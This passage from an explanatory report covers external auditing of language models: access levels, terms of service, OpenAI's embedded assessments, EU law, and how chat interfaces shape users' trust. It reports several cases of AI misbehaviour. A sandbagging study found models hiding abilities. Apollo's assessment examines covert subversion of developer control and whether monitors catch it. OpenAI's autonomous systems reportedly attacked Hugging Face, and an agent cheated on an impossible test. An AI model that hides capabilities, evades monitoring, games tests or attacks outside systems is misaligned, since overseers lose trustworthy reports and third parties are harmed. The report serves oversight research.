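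Casper and colleagues also argue that gradients help auditors find stronger attacks and that fine-tuning brings out abilities a model doesn't normally show. Neither AuditBench nor the edited-prompt study tested these claims. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), black-box tests couldn't reliably identify models that hid their abilities and probes raised false alarms, but fine-tuning on a single correct example brought the hidden abilities back. A repair like the one in the hiring study also requires white-box access. For a closed model, this access depends on the company's permission, unless the law gives auditors a right to it.

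## Getting the access a test needs

Anyone can open a ChatGPT or Claude account and type in questions, and anyone who pays can send requests to the companies' APIs. A tester usually needs the company's permission to automate the chat window, read a model's full reasoning or examine a closed model's weights.

### What the terms of service allow

The terms for chat products mostly rule out automated tests. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output". OpenAI's *Business terms* let customers extract data only as the APIs permit. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid access by bots and scripts, except with an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission.

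Read literally, these rules apply to most of the automated browser tests that compared chat products with APIs, unless the researchers had permission. The rules push testers towards the API, but those same tests found that API results don't reliably show how the chat product behaves. Testers can still paste in questions by hand, but at a minute each, collecting Wang and colleagues' roughly 51,000 chat answers would have taken 850 hours.

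Rate limits make rare faults especially hard to find. Suppose the shop's bot reveals another customer's address once in 10,000 conversations. A tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. At 150 questions every three hours, the pace Wang and colleagues set for their software, one account would need 25 days. Using more accounts would be faster, but a company that notices the pattern can suspend them all.

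OpenAI's business terms also limit what testers can do with a model's output. Customers may use it to train a classifier only if they don't distribute or sell the classifier to others. Some methods for detecting a substituted model depend on such classifiers. A tester bound by these terms could publish the results but not the classifier, which other researchers would need to check those results.

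### What invited testers get

Companies give selected testers more access. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors by default get models that are public or ready for release, and get deeper access when a test requires it. For GPT-5, deeper access included early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay assessors regardless of their findings.

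Some experiments are too large for outsiders to repeat. Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organisations have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results, and changed the fine-tuning process after their comments.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what OpenAI gave it to test GPT-5.6 Sol: API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and answers to a questionnaire. This is still black-box access as Charnock and colleagues define it, since the list includes no token probabilities or activations.

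Testers often have little time as well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such short periods leave little time to fix a faulty test and run it again.

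Invited testers also give up some control over what they publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. OpenAI says it reviews such reports to protect confidential information and check facts. The contract excerpts it has published treat as confidential anything a tester learns from a model that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. One excerpt makes the terms of the contract confidential too. METR disclosed the approval requirement at the top of its post, but readers can't tell whether the review changed anything.

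### Why companies hold back

Token probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. In its last step, a model turns a list of h internal numbers, x, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

s = Wx

Here s is the list of scores and W is a fixed table of weights with one row per token. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h, the width of the network, may be only a few thousand, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same h patterns. If h were 2, the scores for any third prompt would be a combination of the scores for the first two. An attacker who collects enough lists can find h by counting how many are independent. Log probabilities differ from these scores only by a constant within each list, so an attacker can learn nearly as much from them.

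Knowing the width doesn't give someone a copy of the model, but other kinds of access carry larger risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who can fine-tune a model or examine its safety filters learn how to get round its safeguards, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. A dishonest tester could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Someone who reviews several companies could accidentally pass know-how from one to another. Supervising testers also takes employees' time.

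Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. These include temporary accounts that expire, records of every file a tester opens, supervised reading rooms and a single contact person for each evaluation. They also suggest APIs that let testers run some white-box methods without receiving the weights.

Companies also limit access to protect users' privacy, which is why Anthropic let outside researchers see only summaries of conversations with Claude.

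Testers also have secrets to protect, because a company that has seen an auditor's questions could train its next model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluations must protect both parties' privacy, and explores using cryptography and special hardware to do it. OpenAI has offered some assessors a simpler arrangement in which it keeps no record of their prompts, but the assessors have to trust OpenAI to keep its word.

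### Proposals for wider access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, so that evaluators, companies and policymakers can describe an arrangement in the same terms.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with significantly greater abilities |
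| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define this in practical terms. It describes appropriate access as "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", which the researchers equate with AL1, AL2 and AL3 in their own interpretation. Their match would let a company describe black-box access with minimal information as best practice, although the researchers spend much of their paper explaining what such access misses.

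*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four levels by how much they rely on the company's word. Suppose a company tells an auditor that a filter checks every reply. At the lowest level, the auditor might have to take this largely on trust. At a higher level, the auditor would also inspect the company's records and interview its staff. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

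Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. The top two aren't yet feasible. They also want every audit to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true, since a change to the model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days. Several contributors work at Apollo Research, METR or Transluce, which would probably get more work under such a system. But the comparison with financial auditing is reasonable, because companies already show auditors and potential buyers information they would never publish.

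These schemes are for evaluators to whom a company has given access. For other researchers, Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which protect people who test systems in good faith. The protection would apply only to those who follow established best practices, and it would not remove all liability for harm. Some such condition seems necessary, because a competitor copying a model through thousands of automated requests could also claim to be doing research.

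Pu and colleagues, who compared health answers from ChatGPT and the API, call for research APIs that reproduce the consumer product. Requests to such an API would pass through the same system prompt, routing and filters as customers' messages, and testers could automate them without breaking the terms of service. The company would still know which requests came from researchers and could treat them differently. Testers could check by pasting a few hundred of the same questions into the chat window and comparing the two sets of replies statistically.

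Access can also come too late. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that outside investigators have no standard way to obtain evidence from a provider after an incident. Some of that evidence disappears almost at once, because systems rarely save a model's activations or the exact text in its context window. The shop should therefore log the full input to every request, and it could ask for a contract that gives it a right to the provider's records after an incident.

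### What EU law provides

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance with the Act when the information it has already requested from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to include the weights, although the article doesn't mention them.

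The Commission must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, Article 92 doesn't give researchers their own right of access. It also covers the general-purpose model, so it wouldn't by itself give access to the shop's system prompt or refund software.

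Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers rights to data, but it wasn't written with chatbots in mind. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator can require such a service to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. The service can ask the regulator to change the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness. Researchers who meet certain conditions, such as independence from commercial interests, can also get data that is already public on the service.

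These rights can conflict with a company's terms of service. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms had banned even eligible researchers from collecting this data automatically.

Article 40 has two large gaps for testing chat products. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the chatbot or a service that includes it. It also gives access to data a company holds, not a right to run new tests. Most chatbot replies are visible only to the user who received them. Approved researchers might be able to get existing logs, but they couldn't use Article 40 to insist on asking the same question from 50 new accounts.

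### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught faults like the one that led OpenAI's autonomous systems to attack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That fault arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally before release, and that safety depends on the company's monitoring as well as the model.

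After details of the attack emerged, Anthropic announced that it would let evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for assessors later that month, and that these allow time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations to take part.

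| Organisation | What it examines | Access announced |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) so far | Samples of the model during training, its outputs and monitoring records |
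| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The models' internals, through Goodfire's own software |

Goodfire's work comes closest to white-box testing. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the arrangement to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but considers it well short of what Altman promised.

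Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will also publish a list of its access requests and whether OpenAI agreed to each, which will help readers judge the findings.

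Apollo's rules for using conversations with staff are more restrictive. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, perhaps in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

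Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such programmes, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

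### Apollo's complaint and OpenAI's reply

The disagreement became public within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two organisations were still discussing it. Faisal (2026) quotes both statements in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

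OpenAI had announced that Apollo would assess four claims in two stages:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Safeguards would detect the reasoning behind it.

Access to one part of one model's training could provide evidence on the first claim, but only for that model. It would show very little about what models have done in internal use. Nightingale also judged the access insufficient for the claims and smaller than OpenAI had announced. For the first stage, OpenAI had promised access to "selected public and unreleased models", along with training data and monitoring records.

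But "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI, and Chen's word "initial" suggests that more access could follow. The two sides may agree on what OpenAI has offered so far but disagree about whether it is the whole assessment or only the start. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said earlier that the agreement's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

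Talks were continuing in early December. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential to the pilot. If its access stays narrow, Apollo can at least list in its reports the claims it could not assess.

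## How the interface shapes what people believe about the model

Embedded assessors can read training data and monitoring records, but most people know a model only through a chat window. They judge it by its replies and how the product presents those replies, and their judgements affect how carefully they check its answers.

People overestimated chat programs long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist using simple pattern matching. Users credited it with understanding and empathy, a reaction now called the ELIZA effect. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that people take fluent, responsive language as a sign of a person, a rule of thumb that worked for most of history because almost nothing else produced such language.

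Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call anthropomorphism of language models "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They distinguish anthropomorphism, in which users attribute human qualities to a system, from anthropomorphic design, in which its makers add human cues such as a name or a voice. Users can anthropomorphise a system without such cues.

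### Measuring beliefs, trust and reliance

To test how the interface affects people's beliefs about a model, an experimenter can randomly assign them to different presentations of the same model. In a large enough experiment, the groups will be similar in age, experience and everything else, so a clear difference in their beliefs must come from the presentation.

The experimenter can ask people how much they trust the model and which mental capacities they think it has, such as the ability to form intentions, but has to observe whether they rely on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, measures the two separately. It records whether participants choose the same answer as the chatbot, and afterwards asks how much they trust chatbots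 in general.

How much people trust a model can differ from how much they rely on it. A customer may distrust a shop's bot but accept the return deadline it gives because finding the policy would take ten minutes. Another may say they trust the bot but still check the deadline because the refund is large.

Survey questions can also introduce ideas that people hadn't considered. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics. On a rating scale, 75% called it at least somewhat conscious. But when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People mostly mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast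 it replied (22.5%). Many of the 75% may not have thought about whether it was conscious until they saw the survey question.

### Companion, tool or machine

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested whether describing the technology differently is enough to change beliefs about it. In November 2024 they showed each of 470 US adults one of three videos or no video. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn from data. The rest of each video presented language models as machines that generate text, as tools for certain tasks, or as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated how fully language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

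| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Overall human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so its viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. It also appeared in a second experiment nine months later, with 604 new participants. But even after the companion video, most viewers doubted that language models have emotional capacities, and the average rating for these was only 2.15 out of 7.

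People who watched the companion video rated their trust in the outputs at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for those who watched the tool video.

The second experiment also measured reliance. Participants read a fictional model's response to each of eight hard factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, and then answered the question themselves. Half of the responses from the model, called Theta, were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants chose Theta's answer between 74.4% and 76.6% of the time, depending on the video, and these differences could easily be chance. The researchers had picked questions that few people could answer, so participants may have followed Theta whatever they believed about it.

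The machine video's one effect on behaviour was to make people respond more strongly to Theta's contradictions. Across all groups, people agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. Among those who had seen the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. Chen, Kim and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. Vigilance couldn't have made people more accurate in this experiment, because Theta's contradictory responses were right just as often as its consistent ones. Contradictions are probably a better warning sign in ordinary use.

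### Making the same chatbot seem more human

In a second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues changed the chatbot itself for 2,400 people in six countries. Unlike a video shown beforehand, these changes were present throughout the conversation. One set gave the chatbot a human emoji, a name such as Alex, a varying response speed and an informal tone. The other made it warmer and more empathetic, and had it ask friendly follow-up questions. Each participant used a version with one set, both sets or neither.

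On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first set raised the average rating by 0.20, the second by 0.18, and both together by 0.39, about the sum of the two. These effects were smaller than some differences between countries. In the first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the same chatbot an average of 3.98, and people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave it 3.29. That gap of 0.69 is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers grouped the countries after seeing their scores.

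The researchers measured trust by behaviour, using a game with real rewards in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The most and least humanlike versions received almost the same amount (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), and the study was large enough to rule out all but small effects. However, people sent more messages to the most humanlike version, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations.

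These averages may combine opposite reactions from different countries. The humanlike changes raised reported trust in Brazil, but the first set alone lowered it in Japan. With only about 100 people per version in each country, both results need to be replicated. The conversations were about subjects like food, and people might respond differently to a friendly chatbot that advises them on money or illness.

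The choice of face can matter too. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 people which of 60 kinds of question they would want a chatbot to personalise. People who saw the chatbot presented as a White woman called Kate wanted personalisation for 43.5% of questions, compared with 40.6% for those who saw a Black woman called Imani. The figure for the chatbot without a face was between the two. The difference is small, but it suggests that people's attitudes to human faces can carry over to software.

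### Separating the interface from the words

None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluent language. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first set of changes combines interface features, such as the emoji and the response speed, with an informal writing style, and every version of the chatbot wrote fluently.

Indirect evidence suggests that fluent language strongly affects what people believe about a model. In the first study, the researchers told participants that they were talking to a chatbot and instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human, but 68% of participants still rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike.

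A cleaner experiment would vary the interface and the wording separately. The shop could show some customers an answer about refunds in a chat window, with a name and text that appears word by word, and show others the same text on a plain web page. Two more groups would see the same facts as a terse list, either in the chat window or on the page. Comparing groups that read the same text would show the effect of the interface, and comparing groups that used the same interface would show the effect of the wording.

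The language people use about models may also shape what they believe about them. Freire and colleagues point out that a phrase like "ChatGPT says" presents the software as an intentional speaker. They think such grammar could strengthen anthropomorphism, though it may not cause it.

### Displaying the model's reasoning

Many chat products show some of a model's reasoning before its answer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how this affects decisions by having 752 people play hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the correct decision. The AI never had that rating, and the researchers told participants so.

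Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. The others saw a brief or an extensive version of its reasoning, which appeared word by word.

For the first 20 candidates, people's final decisions matched the AI's recommendation 88.7% of the time without reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. For the next 20, when people had important information that the AI lacked, agreement was 77.3% without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. This agreement measures reliance, although the paper calls it "trust".

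The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning and by 15.0 for those who saw extensive reasoning. Part of this difference comes from the first 20 candidates, where following the AI was usually sensible and the reasoning had modestly raised accuracy. But the reasoning also made people less willing to overrule the AI when it lacked the most important fact.

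Agreement alone can't show whether people accept the right answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were right. The participants, in five groups of 25, earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly. The third column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

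| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Full reasoning | 76.0 | 55.2 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this was highest among people who saw no explanation. These results give only weak support to the paper's conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right.

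Each percentage in the middle two columns rests on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points, including the apparent benefit of showing arguments for and against, could easily be chance. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) cites the study as evidence that reasoning and its summaries make people accept more wrong answers, but participants accepted wrong answers slightly less often with summaries than with no explanation. Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests do support the paper's broader warning against treating displayed reasoning as an account of how a model reached its answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a useful way to study the problem, which is to vary the errors and the confident tone of the reasoning separately.

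### Sources and disclaimers

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they only weakly supported the answers. A fair test therefore needs both good and bad citations. The shop could link half of its bot's answers to the correct returns policy and half to an irrelevant page. If customers accepted both equally often, the links would be adding credibility without helping customers check the answers.

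Disclaimers are easy to overlook. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) points out that in January 2026, Claude's notice that it is an AI and can make mistakes appeared under the text box, in the smallest type on the page. A larger notice might not make a chatbot seem less human, since most people in the ten-country study found theirs humanlike after being told what it was. But a notice might still make people check more answers, which that study didn't measure.

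### Should a model look like someone to talk to?

So and colleagues argue that the chat window itself misleads users. They say a good metaphor makes differences as visible as similarities. Chat products copy the turn-taking of messaging apps, pause as if to think, and display text as if someone were speaking, but users learn about the differences only from small print or by accident. Some start to take the metaphor literally, and the researchers worry most about people who are lonely or in distress.

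Some proposed interfaces would expose the data, labour and energy behind a model. One would present the model as a power generator and show how much energy it uses. TalkTuner, an existing system, displays what a model has inferred about its user. Another proposal is to exaggerate human behaviour until it becomes uncomfortable, for example with an office worker who claps loudly after every message, to draw attention to how automatic a chatbot's praise is.

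So and colleagues accept that such designs would add friction and might complicate people's understanding, but they argue that friction can be useful. They cite earlier work in which showing several responses at once encouraged critical thinking and reduced over-reliance. Their paper is a design proposal and has no user data. It cites reports of delusions and suicides among chatbot users, but these reports can't be used to separate the effect of the chat interface from the effect of what the model said. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions even when accessed through the API rather than the chat product.

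There is also a good case for conversation, because people already know how to do it and can correct a misunderstanding in their next message. In the ten-country study, 76% of participants said they would prefer an even more humanlike system.

Describing a model in human terms can also help people predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because that predicts its behaviour well. Thinking that a coding agent "wants" the tests to pass is much more helpful than knowing that it computes token probabilities, because it leads people to expect the agent to cheat on an impossible task, as one of the models in AuditBench did.

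But some human terms lead people to predict a system's behavior wrongly. A customer who thinks the shop's bot "remembers" their last conversation will be wrong if the shop's software doesn't give the model that conversation. Freire and colleagues recommend describing AI systems one capacity at a time, which would let people keep the terms that lead to accurate predictions. Conversation may also matter less to usability than its defenders think. In Chen, Kim and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the tool or machine video were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted than people who saw no video (5.39 and 5.15 out of 7, compared with 4.70).

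An experiment could settle much of this by having people use the same model for several weeks as a chat partner, a form-like tool or a dashboard. The researchers would record how many tasks people finished, how often they accepted right and wrong answers, how well they predicted the model's behaviour in unfamiliar cases, and whether lonely users became dependent on it. The chat window would be justified if its users finished more tasks, predicted the model's behaviour well and didn't accept more wrong answers. If the other groups rejected more wrong answers and worked nearly as fast, So and colleagues would have a strong case.

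Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 55% to 50% in the share of wrong answers people accept, each group would need nearly 1,600 judgements of wrong answers. If each person made four, that would take about 390 people per group, and somewhat more if the same person's judgements tend to be alike.

### What users know about the hidden layers

People can't take into account software they don't know about. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts. 43.1% said they knew these instructions existed, 45.0% said they had suspected it, and 11.9% were unaware. The general public probably knows less, because 44% of the participants used AI at least daily. Some participants may also have said they had suspected that system prompts existed only because the survey described them.

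Most participants (89%) wanted some transparency about system prompts, but they disagreed about its form. Only 27% wanted to see the full prompt, and 23% preferred a summary. More than half wanted information when the system changed, which could help them understand why its answers differed. In July 2025, for example, xAI added and removed instructions for Grok several times within a week, and a user who noticed different answers might have attributed them to the model rather than to its instructions.

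Fewer people seem to know about personalisation. In April and May 2025, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked ChatGPT users about its memory bank, a list of saved facts that users can inspect and edit. They found that 68% didn't know it existed, including 55% of those whose own list contained something. The data come from the same field study that Wang, Ho and Koyejo used to measure how much answers vary between accounts. Awareness was higher in a much smaller study, *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), where 15 of the 20 participants knew that information could carry over between chats and 12 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

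What people say about personalisation also depends on when and how they are asked. After looking at their memory lists, 91% of users in the field study said they would keep using memory. Once they had seen personalised answers to a series of questions, only 26% still wanted it on. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues report that users said they valued privacy, but that a $0.40 payment made them twice as likely to share their memory data.

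ChatGPT usually saves memories without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that direct commands from users accounted for only 4.6% of 7,051 memory updates, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports almost the same proportion for 2,050 entries from 80 users. Yet OpenAI's help page told users in early 2026 that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembered. Users can delete what it saves, but only if they know where to look. Even that may no longer be enough, because a newer system updates itself from past conversations and OpenAI admits that users can't see all of it, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*.

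ChatGPT has sometimes switched models partway through a session without notice, and researchers who read whole conversations couldn't always tell whether it had. Users may find it even harder to tell. Asking people only whether they know about switching wouldn't show whether they can detect it. It would be better to ask them which model wrote their latest reply and compare their answers with the session data.

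### One model under two system prompts

Asking the chatbot about itself is a poor way to learn about it. Suppose the shop runs two help windows on the same snapshot, with the same settings but different system prompts.

The first prompt tells the model that the ability to edit its memory is "a key part of what makes you a sentient person", a line from a prompt printed in *AUGUSTUS* (2025), a paper about an agent with long-term memory. The second prompt tells the model not to claim a body or emotions, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' prompt did. It also tells the model to use a summary of past conversations without directly saying that it has one, an instruction taken from *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalisation over time. Both windows receive the same summary of the customer's earlier chats.

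A customer who complained about a cracked kettle last month asks the bot in each window, "Are you a person, and do you remember me?" The first bot might say that it is a sentient person and remembers the kettle. The second might say that it is software with no record of earlier chats, and then recommend a sturdier kettle.

The two bots have identical weights, so their answers differ because of the prompts, and the customer has learned nothing about whether the model is sentient. The question about memory is also ambiguous, because the weights contain nothing about this customer but the shop's software supplies the summary each time. The second bot's denial is therefore true only if the question is about the model rather than the whole product.

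Real chatbots make similar mistakes about much simpler facts. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had users ask ChatGPT whether it knew their name. Of the 251 users who had entered their name in its custom instructions, 39% were told that it didn't know. Of the 149 who hadn't, 76% got the same answer. Suppose a user can't remember whether they entered their name and thinks the chances are even. If ChatGPT says it doesn't know the name, the probability that they never entered it rises only to

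0.76 / (0.76 + 0.39) = 66%

ChatGPT also gave names for 36 users who hadn't entered one, and 21 of them were correct. The correct names may have come from its memory or elsewhere in the account.

Users can check a name against their settings, but they have no such record for a chatbot's claims about its feelings or its reasons. A tester can put the same question to one snapshot under many system prompts, with about 30 fresh conversations for each, and see which answers change. An answer that changes with the prompt is weak evidence about the model, while one that stays the same probably comes from the weights, though it may show only how the company trained the model to talk about itself.
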